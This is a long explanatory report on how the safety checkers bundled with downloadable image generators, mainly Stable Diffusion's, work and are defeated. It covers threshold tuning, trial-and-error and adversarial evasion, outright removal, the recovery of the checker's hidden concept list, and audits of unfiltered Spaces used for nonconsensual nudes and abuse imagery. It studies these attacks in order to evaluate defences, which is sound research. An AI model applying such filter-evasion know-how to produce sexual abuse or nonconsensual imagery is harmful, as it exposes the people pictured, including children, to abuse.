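# How safety filters shipped with locally run generative models are defeated

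## What a bundled safety filter is and what the user controls

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media after training on many examples. Some run only on their developers' servers, while others are free to download and run on people's own laptops and phones. Developers often include a content filter with a downloadable model to catch nudity or other material they don't want it to deliver. Such a filter is bundled, meaning that users receive its code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training and computes with afterwards) along with the generative model.

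The best-known case is the nudity checker packaged with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. Boykis noted in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that people could run the model at home on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. According to Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, the early release to researchers had no checker until three days before the public release. The generator already worked without it, which suggests that the two are separate components.

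### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image system is a chain of smaller models, and *Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. A text encoder turns the user's written prompt into numbers. A diffusion model, trained to predict the random noise mixed into images, then starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by those numbers, until it has a small compressed version of a picture. A decoder expands that into a full-size image.

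A prompt filter checks the request before the system generates anything, using a word list or a classifier. An output checker inspects the finished image or text before the user sees it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a recent image model with downloadable weights, comes with both kinds of filter. With language models, a guard model often does either job. It is a separate language or vision-language model that labels prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe.

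A prompt filter saves the computation of generating an image that would be blocked anyway, but it checks only the text, so odd or misleading wording can get past it. An output checker runs after the image is generated and examines it directly, so, as Li and colleagues argue, it is better at handling malicious prompts that its designers didn't anticipate.

*SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on filtering for image generators, classes both as external defences because they work alongside the generator and leave its weights alone. Internal defences alter the generator. Developers may use concept erasure, which means editing a model's weights so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. They can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, or by another method.

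The separation is visible in the software. Hugging Face, which makes the widely used Diffusers library for running these models, describes diffusion systems in its documentation as assemblies of components. The tutorial *Stable Diffusion Inference with Diffusers (low-level)* prints the version 1.4 configuration, which lists the safety checker as a component alongside the text encoder, the denoising network and the model that contains the decoder.

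### How the Stable Diffusion checker works

The checker in Stable Diffusion v1.4 depends on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when their meanings are similar. In this checker, each embedding has 768 entries. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built CLIP from 400 million images with accompanying text. The researchers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of 32,768 pairs, pushing each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

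The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two pointing in opposite directions score −1.

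Since images and phrases share one space, a phrase can serve as a detector. To find out whether a picture shows a dog, one can embed the picture and the words "a photo of a dog" and compute their similarity, without training a dog classifier. The makers of the Stable Diffusion checker used this method to detect nudity, embedding 17 short phrases and storing the results in the checker. They did not publish the phrases, but Rando and colleagues later recovered them and found that all 17 concern nudity or sex.

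After the generator finishes a picture, the checker runs it through CLIP's image encoder and computes its similarity to each of the 17 stored embeddings. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter blocks the picture if any score exceeds its threshold. In the 2022 code, which Boykis reproduces, the program then overwrote the entire picture with zeros, which a screen shows as black, and printed a warning. The developers chose the thresholds by hand. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's proposed addition to the model's documentation, describes a "hand-engineered weight" for each concept.

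A threshold of 0.19 is fairly demanding, even on a scale that goes up to 1, because CLIP scores seldom come near 1 even for good matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited the filtering of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. With the version of CLIP that the checker also uses, the cut-off that kept the best-matching 30% of pairs was 0.243. The comparison is rough, since web captions are usually longer than the checker's one- or two-word phrases, but it suggests that a difference of 0.01 in either direction can matter.

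The checker also holds three "special care" concepts, which describe children. A match with one of these blocks nothing by itself, so an ordinary picture of a child at play goes through. What a match does is make the checker stricter about the other 17. The code that Hugging Face (2023) published computes, for each concept,

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

and blocks the picture if any score is above zero. The adjustment starts at 0 and becomes 0.01 once a special care concept has matched, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Take a picture with a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19:

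| | No special care match | Special care match |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Threshold | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adjustment | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| What the user sees | the picture | a black image |

The extra strictness is slight. A picture that scored 0.175 on the same concept would get through in both columns.

The pseudocode in the appendix of the paper by Rando and colleagues appears to reverse the adjustment. It sets the adjustment to 0 when a special care concept matches and 0.01 when none does, so the picture in the example would go black without a special care match. According to the paper's main text, a match lowers the thresholds, and this is how Hugging Face's code works. In both the code and the pseudocode, "cosine distance" is actually a similarity, so a larger number means a closer match.

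No setting of these numbers removes all mistakes. According to a comment in Hugging Face's code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures. Boykis, for example, requested a picture of dolphins and got a black image. The program reported only that it had detected possible adult content, so Boykis could only guess that the picture was close to one of the 17 concepts.

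### Seeing decisions, reading weights, changing the program

How people attack a filter depends on whether they can see its decisions, read its weights, or change the program that runs it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists the ability to submit queries and the ability to modify source code as separate capabilities, and treats knowledge of the model as a different dimension.

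Writers on image generators often use the term "white-box" less carefully. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of the field by Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), defines a white-box attacker as someone with unrestricted access to parameters, architecture and source code, and Li and colleagues add the power to alter the parameters. It is clearer to call an attack white-box only when the attacker can read the filter's weights and compute with them, and to call it removal when someone takes the filter out of the program, which requires hardly any understanding of how the filter works.

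Someone who sees only a filter's decisions can still evade it by trial and error, which is called a black-box attack. The attacker rewords the prompt, or keeps it and changes the random noise that generation starts from, then checks the result. The warning in the 2022 Stable Diffusion code recommended that users who got a black image try again with a different prompt or seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). That was sensible advice for someone in Boykis's position, but it also describes the simplest black-box attack. A server operator can notice a long run of blocked requests and suspend the account, whereas an attacker on a home computer is limited only by patience and electricity.

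Studies of evasion report two figures that are easy to confuse. The bypass rate is the share of attempts that the filter lets through, whether or not the result is what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under the study's own definition, which usually requires both passing the filter and producing the intended content. Suppose 80 of 100 reworded prompts get past a nudity checker, but 50 of the 80 images show a fully dressed person because the rewording also changed what the model generated. The bypass rate is 80%, and the attack success rate under the usual definition is 30%.

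Someone who has the filter's weights can use them to compute a way to evade it. Every step from an image's pixels to its similarity score is arithmetic, so they can work out how a slight change to each pixel would move the score, and look for a combination of changes that brings the image below the threshold while a human viewer notices little or nothing. A small change to an input, computed to alter a model's decision, is called an adversarial perturbation. If the weights are secret, the attacker can compute the change on a public substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. NIST uses the term transferability for an attack on one model also working on another. An attack on the Stable Diffusion checker doesn't need a surrogate, because the checker's image encoder is a CLIP model that OpenAI published.

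A person who can read a filter's weights on a home computer can normally change the program too, and removing the filter is far less work than evading it by computation. Evasion by computation matters when the attacker's copy of the filter and the copy under attack are on different machines, because what someone learns from one copy applies to all the others. For example, a website may run the same public checker on its own server, or a phone may hold a filter that its owner can extract and study but not replace.

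Changing the program allows removal. The attacker does not have to find a picture that the checker misjudges, because the checker no longer runs.

### The argument from control

That last power leads to a general objection to bundled filters, which Li and colleagues put in mathematical form. Write M for the generator, with its text encoder, diffusion model and decoder, and F for the output checker, which returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The product that the developer ships turns a prompt x into

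nothing, if F(M(x)) = 1; M(x), if F(M(x)) = 0.

In the formula, M produces the complete picture before F is applied, so a user who runs both can run M alone and get the pictures F would have withheld. A prompt filter can be skipped in the same way, because M accepts prompts that no filter has checked.

A filter that never made a mistake would be as easy to disable as one that wrongly blocks pictures of dolphins. Li and colleagues rate output checkers as the most accurate form of moderation, but in the same passage they reject them as a defence against this attacker, who can disable the call to the checker in the code.

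Security researchers knew this problem long before image generators existed. Software companies want to stop customers from removing copy protection or cheating in online games, but the customers have full control of the machines on which the software runs. Researchers call an attack by someone with this control a man-at-the-end attack. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2023), a review of 571 papers, states that current techniques cannot completely prevent such attacks and that an attacker with enough time and resources will always succeed. Defenders instead try to make an attack require more time and resources than it is worth. They scramble the code to slow the attacker down, and they give customers different versions so that an attack on one does not work on the others.

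The Stable Diffusion checker had little of this protection. Its developers hid the concepts but published the code, and every user received the same files. Removing the checker took little effort for the first person who tried it, and even less for anyone who later downloaded that person's version.

*Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) concludes that defenders can rely only on protections inside the protected software or on servers they control. For a generative model, that means either building the filter into the model or running it on such a server. Li and colleagues attempt the first with a decoder designed not to render unsafe images.

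According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* model card, the filters on the company's own servers for child sexual abuse material and for intimate images made without consent come from an outside firm, and developers who build on the service cannot adjust or remove them. The downloadable version also includes filters, but the obligation to run them or review the output by hand is a licence term rather than a technical restriction. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can deploy open-weight models without appropriate safeguards, in some cases on consumer hardware, and presents the supplied filters as one layer among several, meant to prevent widespread misuse rather than all of it.

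### What the argument leaves open

Most practical questions about a bundled filter depend on what users actually do, which the argument from control does not address. Stable Diffusion's early users ranged from children to professional artists, according to Rando and colleagues, and many did not want to see nudity they had not asked for. A filter that stays on by default spares them that. It also helps businesses that build apps on the model and want to keep explicit pictures from their customers. For all these users, the filter's accuracy matters a great deal and how easily it can be removed hardly matters. How many users belong to this group is an empirical question that cannot be answered by reasoning about the software's structure.

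The argument also assumes that a machine's owner decides what runs on it. This is usually true of home computers, but phone makers commonly restrict which programs a phone will accept and check that nobody has altered them, so an owner may be unable to replace an app with a version that lacks the filter. The owner can still try to evade the filter by trial and error, or by computation if someone extracts the weights.

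Whether a device is locked matters most for client-side scanning, which checks a user's content on their own device, often before it is encrypted or sent. This filter may work against the owner's wishes. Some scanning systems compare an image's perceptual hash, a short code designed to stay the same when the image is slightly altered, with a list of hashes of known illegal images, rather than classifying what the image shows.

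Other filters protect the owner from somebody else. An owner who has chosen to have their phone blur nude pictures from strangers has no reason to remove the filter. The sender has a motive to defeat it but can't remove it, because they control the picture and have no access to the program on the recipient's phone. But anyone can buy the same model of phone, send pictures to it, and see which ones it blurs.

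## Removal in practice: records from repositories, forums and investigators

People began removing the Stable Diffusion checker within days of its release, and evidence of this survives in forum threads and the bibliographies of research papers. More recently, watchdog groups have examined what people make with unfiltered models. These records are good evidence that people remove filters and of the reasons they give, but weak evidence of how common removal is.

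### August 2022

Stability AI announced a release to researchers on 10 August 2022 and made the model public on 22 August, according to a timeline reconstructed by Rando and colleagues. The safety checker arrived on 19 August, so researchers with access could run the model without it for nine days.

ActuIA, a site that covers AI, reported that the model leaked before its public release and that users of the forum 4chan generated nude images with it. Copies from before 19 August had no checker, so these users may not have had one to remove.

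*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites an August 2022 tutorial with a title about removing the filter in five seconds. The tutorial must have appeared within twelve days of the filter's release. The five seconds may be an exaggeration, but Gandikota and colleagues agree that the filter is easy to disable because its code and weights are public.

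### The official off switch

At first, users removed the safety checker by editing their installed copy of the software. That autumn, Hugging Face's Diffusers library made removal a supported option. From version 0.5.1, users could load Stable Diffusion 1.4 without its checker by changing a setting. Students of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning online, learned of this in a forum thread called *Lesson 9 official topic*.

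The person who announced this option said it was for experimentation and research. They warned students not to use it in production services, demos or anything else facing the public, because doing so might breach the licence the students had accepted.

That warning separates uses by who will see the pictures. A student learning alone how the generator works exposes nobody else to unwanted nudity, while the owner of a public demo might expose thousands of people. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't cover users who make abusive pictures in private and post them afterwards. It also depends entirely on goodwill, because the setting works the same way for the student and the demo's owner.

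Users could already remove the filter before the switch was added. The switch saved them some effort and made removal easier to see. A developer who uses it leaves a plain setting in their own program, where a colleague or an auditor can find it, whereas an edit to the library's files on one machine is easy to overlook.

### The reasons users give

The Hugging Face thread *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?* is the most detailed record of why people wanted to remove the checker. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work" and refers to nudity and other explicit material.) Most of the complaints are about false alarms. One user who mainly requested geometric patterns and fractals often got the warning. Another got it with the model's sample prompt, an astronaut riding a horse. A third disabled the checker because almost every prompt triggered the warning, including one for a picture of the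 sun wearing sunglasses.

Strict thresholds alone probably wouldn't cause an alarm on nearly every prompt, so some of these users may have had a faulty installation. But the checker does block harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues also ran into this, and when they reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), by Schramowski and colleagues, presents a way to steer the generator away from inappropriate images. To evaluate their results automatically, they used two other classifiers instead of the built-in checker because the checker had a high false positive rate (the share of harmless pictures it blocks).

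The user who started the thread had a different reason. The model's stated purposes included probing its limitations and biases, and this user asked how anyone could do that if the filter blacked out pictures without explanation. Rando and colleagues later partly met this need with a public notebook (a web page that runs code) where anyone can submit a picture and see which concepts it matched. Researchers can use it to learn why the checker blocked a picture while leaving the filter on, but they still have to see the pictures to study what the generator produces.

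One user in the thread wanted to adjust the filter rather than remove it. This user posted the checker's scores for two pictures that had passed, the closer one by 0.023, and wanted the software to report such scores routinely. The user also wanted people to be able to make the filter stronger or weaker, down to a fixed minimum that would still block the worst material. The official switch had no middle setting, so anyone who found the checker slightly too strict had to put up with it or turn it off. A filter with many false alarms will lead some people to turn it off when they would have accepted a milder one.

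Another user confirmed that removal took a couple of lines of code but withheld the details because the authors had chosen to include a safety feature and the discussion was on their platform. Other people supplied the details anyway, but some readers still got stuck. One had opened a compiled file, full of unreadable characters, and asked which of them to delete. Another was running the model on Hugging Face's servers and could find no way to change the files, as a user running it locally could.

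All of these people were posting in public, where the model's developers could read what they wrote, and someone who planned to make abusive pictures would have had good reason to mention a harmless subject such as fractals instead. The thread is therefore better evidence that false alarms led some people to remove the filter than that false alarms were the usual motive.

### Explicit and abusive uses

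What people did with the model suggests other motives. Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to explicit Stable Diffusion images. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists deepfakes made with the model in its first week and classifies the cause as human and intentional.

People who want explicit pictures do not necessarily want to abuse anyone, but the checker treats the results alike because it scores nudity and cannot determine whether the person pictured exists or has consented. An adult who removes it to make erotic art of invented characters may be breaking no law. Investigators worry most about intimate pictures of real people who never consented.

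Some users prepare for that. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 image models designed to recreate particular people's likenesses. They did so after Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned such models under pressure from payment processors. The same can happen with any file that people have already downloaded, including a copy of a program without its filter, because deleting it from one site leaves every other copy in place.

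A nudity checker that is running properly should block a nude picture whoever is in it, so a model of someone's face doesn't get past it. But for a person who has already found such a model and installed it at home, switching off the checker is a very small extra step.

### Whether today's applications use the filters

Developers of newer image models have taken different approaches. Gandikota and colleagues note that Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images, which moved part of the safeguard into the model itself. On its current safety page, *Stable Safety*, the company commits to publishing its models' code and parameters so that researchers and authorities can examine them, and points to a licence that bans unlawful or exploitative use of its most capable models. Neither measure stops an image from reaching the user. Black Forest Labs, by contrast,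 supplies filters with the FLUX models described earlier.

A filter that comes with a model does nothing until an application runs it, so the person who writes the application often decides whether to use it. The best recent evidence on these decisions comes from a study for the watchdog group AI Forensics. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examines Hugging Face's Spaces, small applications that anyone can build on the site and that other people use in a web browser.

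On 25 June 2026, AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. It then used a language model to search the source code of those that produce images or video for any moderation. It found a check on the output in 3% of them and a check on prompts or input images in none. Most of those that checked their output used the Stable Diffusion checker from 2022.

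The true share may be somewhat higher than 3%, though the audit would have to have made a great many errors for it to be a majority. The audit covered only the code that a Space's author had written, so it would miss filters run by an outside company to which the Space sends requests. It would also miss the checker that runs automatically when a Space loads Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the ordinary way, though probably few popular Spaces in 2026 still use a model that old. The language model may also have misread some code, a risk that Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge.

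This survey covers hosted Spaces, not programs on people's own computers. A Space's author decides whether to leave out the filter, and visitors have no say. Still, desktop developers face much the same choice, often with the same downloadable models, and nothing suggests that they are more likely to include filters. Model makers who leave filtering to application developers are relying on people who, on Hugging Face at least, rarely do it.

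### Seven models out of nine

An application with no filter does little harm if its model won't produce explicit pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore gave each of the models behind the top image-editing Spaces a picture of a clothed person and one plain request to undress them, without trying to get round any safeguard. The picture was AI-generated, so the test had no real victim. Seven of the nine models complied.

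AI Forensics chose the nine models using Hugging Face's default "relevance" ranking, which does not necessarily reflect use, and says it tested the models rather than the finished Spaces. In reporting the result, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes the nine as the most used editing tools on the site. Nine models from the top of a ranking are enough to show that a person can quickly find one that complies, but too few to estimate what share of all image-editing models would.

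Politicians reacted within two days of publication. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the same result in a letter to Hugging Face and asked what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

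AI Forensics also set up image-editing Spaces to learn what visitors ask for. Nothing in the Spaces' names or descriptions suggested nudity. They recorded each submission and returned an error message without generating anything. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked some of the sorting by hand.

Of these requests, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the submitted picture, and in 95% of those cases the person was a woman. Requests to sexualise women therefore numbered about 650, or three in every five of the total. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Recognisable people, such as celebrities, featured in only 3.6% of the requests, so the typical target was unknown to the public, though the researchers could not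 tell how many of the people pictured were real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because Spaces that advertise nudity would attract even more sexual requests. That is likely true of those Spaces, but 73% isn't necessarily the minimum for image editing in general. Plenty of mainstream services will retouch an ordinary photo, but people whom those services turn away have to look elsewhere and may try one unfamiliar Space after another. The error message could also have prompted some visitors to reword and resend a request, and each new wording would count as a separate submission. AI Forensics stored no accounts or network addresses, to protect visitors' privacy, so nobody can say how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

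Unlike the maker of a downloadable program, a host can test tools like these and take down those that fail. In a 5 August update to the web page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics reported that it had built a prototype that tests whether an application can make intimate images without consent, and had used it to identify such Spaces automatically. Hugging Face could run a similar test on everything it hosts, but not on a program on somebody's home computer.

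### Abuse imagery and locally run models

Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people typically generate such pictures on cloud services rather than on their own machines, which removes the need for technical skill. Offenders who make sexual abuse imagery of children appear to behave differently, at least in the communities that the Internet Watch Foundation monitors. The foundation, a British organisation, has legal permission to view and assess this material, and its analysts also read offenders' forums.

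According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), open-source models remain these offenders' "tool of choice". The models run locally, accept any prompt and lack meaningful moderation. Some dark web forums advise members against cloud services and ban those who use them for this purpose. Members worry that a company could record what they did and trace it to them.

If offenders avoid servers because servers keep records, they would prefer a local model even if the server's filter were no stricter than the local one. A removable filter is also hardly an obstacle to the many offenders who fine-tune models on abuse imagery and exchange the results. In December 2025, analysts found 202 such models on a single forum.

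However, "tool of choice" is a judgement by analysts who read the forums, not the result of a count. It applies best to the offenders on those forums, who care greatly about anonymity. The foundation also reports on "nudify" apps and chatbots that produce illegal images for people with little technical skill.

The Internet Watch Foundation does count the images and videos its analysts assess as criminal. Its web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025. The other 7,000 or so, from 2024, are nearly all still images. In October 2026, the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reported that the count for the first half of the year had already exceeded the count for all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures,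 and InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) adds that they cover still images only.

| Period | AI-made still images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not covered |

The headline increase of 40% compares six months with twelve. Per month, analysts found about 2.8 times as many still images in early 2026 as in 2025. On the other hand, 2025 was a low year for stills, with about a third fewer than in 2024, so a comparison with 2024 gives a smaller rise of about 1.8 times per month. (The 2025 figures don't quite add up: subtracting the videos from the total of 8,029 leaves 4,586 stills rather than 4,512. The gap is too small to matter here.)

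The foundation cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It suggests that the open-source video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the jump in videos. Its analysts also have the impression that some offenders moved from stills to video, which would help explain the dip, but the foundation does not record such moves.

These figures don't separate images made on home computers from images made on servers, or show which were made after somebody removed a filter. Software sometimes records in an image file which model produced it, but offenders can delete this. Much of the activity is also invisible to the foundation, because it takes place on offline machines and encrypted networks. Local use is harder to observe than hosted use, so it could well account for a smaller share of the material analysts find than of the material offenders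 make.

Reports from victims have the same gap, because a child who finds a faked sexual image of themselves will seldom know what program made it. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) describes 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed somebody had faked or manipulated a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

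### The missing counts

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of users who switch their filters off. A program on a home computer need not report its settings, and download counts don't show whether people kept the filter, removed it or stopped using the program. Forum threads attract users with a problem to solve, so they contain few posts from people whose filter works well or who removed it without needing help. Developers could ask users to share their settings, but those who had turned off the filter would probably be the least willing to agree.

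The harm that a default filter prevents is even harder to count. If a teenager tries to undress a classmate in a photo, gets a black image and loses interest, neither of them appears in any database. To measure this harm, researchers would have to compare similar groups of users who started with the filter on and with it off. The AI Forensics logging study came fairly close to a test, because its visitors made more than a thousand real requests and got something like a refusal. But they thought they had run into a technical fault, and the researchers kept no record of who they were, so nobody knows how many gave up and how many went on to one of the other 1.5 million Spaces.

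## Reverse engineering the Stable Diffusion safety checker

People who leave the safety checker on, unlike those who switch it off, need to know what it blocks, especially if they are building an application for others. In 2022 the developers had not told them, having published the 17 blocked concepts only as embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers. Rando and colleagues worked out which words the embeddings represented less than eight weeks after the filter appeared.

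### Why an embedding resembles a weak password hash

A careful website stores a hash of each customer's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a customer logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can try a dictionary attack, hashing every word in a long list and looking for a match. This quickly finds a password that is an ordinary word, but fails against a long random one because it won't be on the list.

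Storing the 17 phrases as embeddings did little to hide them. Nobody can read a phrase off 768 numbers, but anyone can run CLIP's text encoder on a guess and compare the result with the stored embedding. The guesses were easy to narrow down because the phrases in a nudity filter are likely to be short, sexual and in English.

An embedding is weaker than a real hash in one respect, because an attacker can tell when a guess is getting close. CLIP is designed to put similar meanings close together, so a guess that gets one word of a two-word phrase right will usually score higher than an unrelated word. With a good password hash, a nearly correct guess produces a code as different from the right one as any other wrong guess does.

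### The attack

Rando and colleagues first had to identify which CLIP encoder the checker used. OpenAI had released several versions, and the checker's developers had not documented their choice. The researchers found it in proposed code changes that the developers had not yet merged.

Next they assembled a dictionary from five public sources: the 10,000 most common English words, two lists of obscenities, a list of body parts, and the names of all Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. They ran the text encoder on each entry and compared the result with every stored embedding. If T(w) is the embedding of a candidate w, and eᵢ is one of the stored embeddings, the candidate is a match when

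cos(T(w), eᵢ) = 1

A score of 1 is possible here because both sides of the comparison are text, though it would be extraordinary for a picture and a phrase. The same encoder always produces the same 768 numbers for the same phrase, and a different phrase is very unlikely to match all of them by accident.

A single word could not exactly match the embedding of a longer phrase. When the search found no match, the researchers recorded the ten closest words and used them to guess the phrase by hand. Two of the blocked concepts they recovered exactly were two-word phrases guessed this way.

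They recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts exactly, along with two of the three special care concepts, which describe children. Their guesses for the other three were close, with similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar, apparently per hour. That minute doesn't include the time spent finding the encoder or guessing phrases by hand.

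Longer phrases would have given the developers only limited protection. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini et al., 2024) reused four of the five word lists and counted 11,913 words. If trying a dictionary of 12,000 words takes a minute, trying every two-word combination would take 12,000 minutes, or a little over eight days, and cost at most $200 at a dollar an hour. Trying every three-word combination would take about 270 years on the same card, but an attacker who can tell when a guess is close doesn't have to try them all.

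After the paper came out, somebody told the researchers that the list already existed in plain text in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Nothing in the repository connected the list to the checker, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when asked publicly about the hidden concepts. The list confirmed the exact matches and corrected the three guesses. It also had five special care concepts where the checker has three, and Rando and colleagues could not explain the difference.

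Two of the corrections were trivial, because one guess had used a synonym and another had left out an adjective. The third was more important because the researchers had guessed a phrase about a person of any age, with a similarity of 0.93, but the true phrase referred to a child. A score that high was good evidence of the general subject but not of the exact words, and here the missing word changed what the filter seemed to be for.

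### What the filter covered

All 17 blocked concepts concern nudity or sex, so none covers violence, gore or other disturbing images. This explains why Rando and colleagues had already found by experiment that violent images got through, including some that showed children being harmed. The special care concepts don't help, because they only make the checker stricter about nudity and sex.

Anyone could read the thresholds in the checker's files, but without the words nobody could tell which concept each one applied to. Nine of the 17 concepts have a threshold of 0.19. One, a general word for sexual material, has a stricter threshold of 0.18, and the other seven have thresholds between 0.20 and 0.22. A developer who knows which concept is causing false alarms can relax only that threshold.

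*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which invited the public to find prompts that produced harmful images, reported that the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had judged unsafe. Some of the missed images were outside the checker's narrow scope, but others were sexual images that it should have caught.

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) graded the checker only on sexual images. Qu and colleagues used the paper by Rando and colleagues and the LAION list to decide which categories to grade it on. They compared eight classifiers by F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that flags every unsafe image and no safe ones. The checker scored 0.785, a respectable result for a filter that nobody had trained to recognise nudity. Of the other classifiers tested on sexual content, only GPT-4V, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, scored higher (0.847). The checker did better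 on images from the web (0.833) than on AI-generated ones (0.727), which are the only kind it checks in Stable Diffusion.

### False alarms about one politician

Rando and colleagues also found that the checker often blocked a harmless request for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool in a swimsuit. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts, each made with different random starting noise. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none.

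The blocked pictures that the researchers published contain no nudity. All of them exceeded the threshold for the concept "NSFW", and some matched other concepts too. The researchers concluded that CLIP places pictures of Trump unusually close to "NSFW", perhaps because of what it learned from the web.

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts for the comparison subjects. If there were 15 for each, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 8 to 0 only about once in 900 comparisons. But 15 attempts without a block would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five, so the test does not rule out false alarms for the other subjects. The researchers also noticed the problem before they measured it. Their result shows that the checker can give very different results for similar requests, but not how often this happens or which people it affects most.

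Because every picture came from Stable Diffusion, part of the difference could also come from how the generator depicts each person. Kazemi and colleagues removed the generator from the experiment. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly altered an image until it had a high CLIP similarity score for a given phrase, then ran the result through the Stable Diffusion checker. For one actress's name, the checker flagged 94 of 100 images. It also flagged all three images they made from the phrase "a beautiful landscape".

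Many of the images did contain nudity that nobody had requested, so these were not all false alarms. They show that CLIP associates some people's names with sexual material, which Kazemi and colleagues found especially among famous women. The researchers used a smaller version of CLIP than the checker's, so their results make the explanation for the Trump pictures more plausible but don't prove it.

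For a false alarm rate, one needs a large collection of harmless pictures. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran the checker on three collections of ordinary photographs:

| Photographs | Number tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People, from a collection of captioned web images | 11,106 | 520 (4.7%) |
| People, from a standard research collection | 11,628 | 144 (1.2%) |
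| No people | 11,685 | 131 (1.1%) |

The checker flagged 5.5% of photographs of women and 4.1% of photographs of men in the first collection, but it flagged women and men at almost the same rate in the second. The first collection may simply contain more revealing pictures, since its makers were less selective. Children had the highest flag rate of any age group, at 9.1%, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64.

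Leu and colleagues could not explain the figure for children, although they noticed that many of the flagged pictures showed babies undressed or in nappies. The special care concepts may also contribute. An innocent picture of a child can trigger the stricter thresholds, which then block it at a score that would be allowed for a picture of an adult. The researchers did not test this explanation, and another classifier in their audit also flagged children more often than adults despite having no such rule.

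### What a word list cannot tell

The recovered words are the concepts the developers used CLIP to detect, but which images the checker blocks depends on CLIP. Leu and colleagues covered parts of the wrongly flagged photographs to find what had triggered the checker. The triggers included sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The researchers suspected that some of the hidden concepts had similar shapes. Six of the 17 do name body parts, but the error with doughnuts would be hard to predict from the list.

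Abstract art is another example. Rando and colleagues examined two abstract images shared by a Twitter user and found that both matched a special care concept as well as blocked ones. This supports the forum user's complaint that requests for geometric patterns and fractals kept producing warnings. The checker may also occasionally block a violent picture, even though no concept on the list covers violence, because CLIP places it near a sexual phrase.

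The study also can't show why the developers left violence out. They may have considered nudity the most urgent problem, or they may have had only a few days to prepare a filter and started with the easiest category. The method worked because this checker stores embeddings of short phrases, and the encoder that made them is public. It doesn't work on the many image filters that are trained on thousands of labelled pictures, because they contain no phrases to recover. An outsider has to test those filters with images, as Qu and colleagues did.

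### The argument over secrecy

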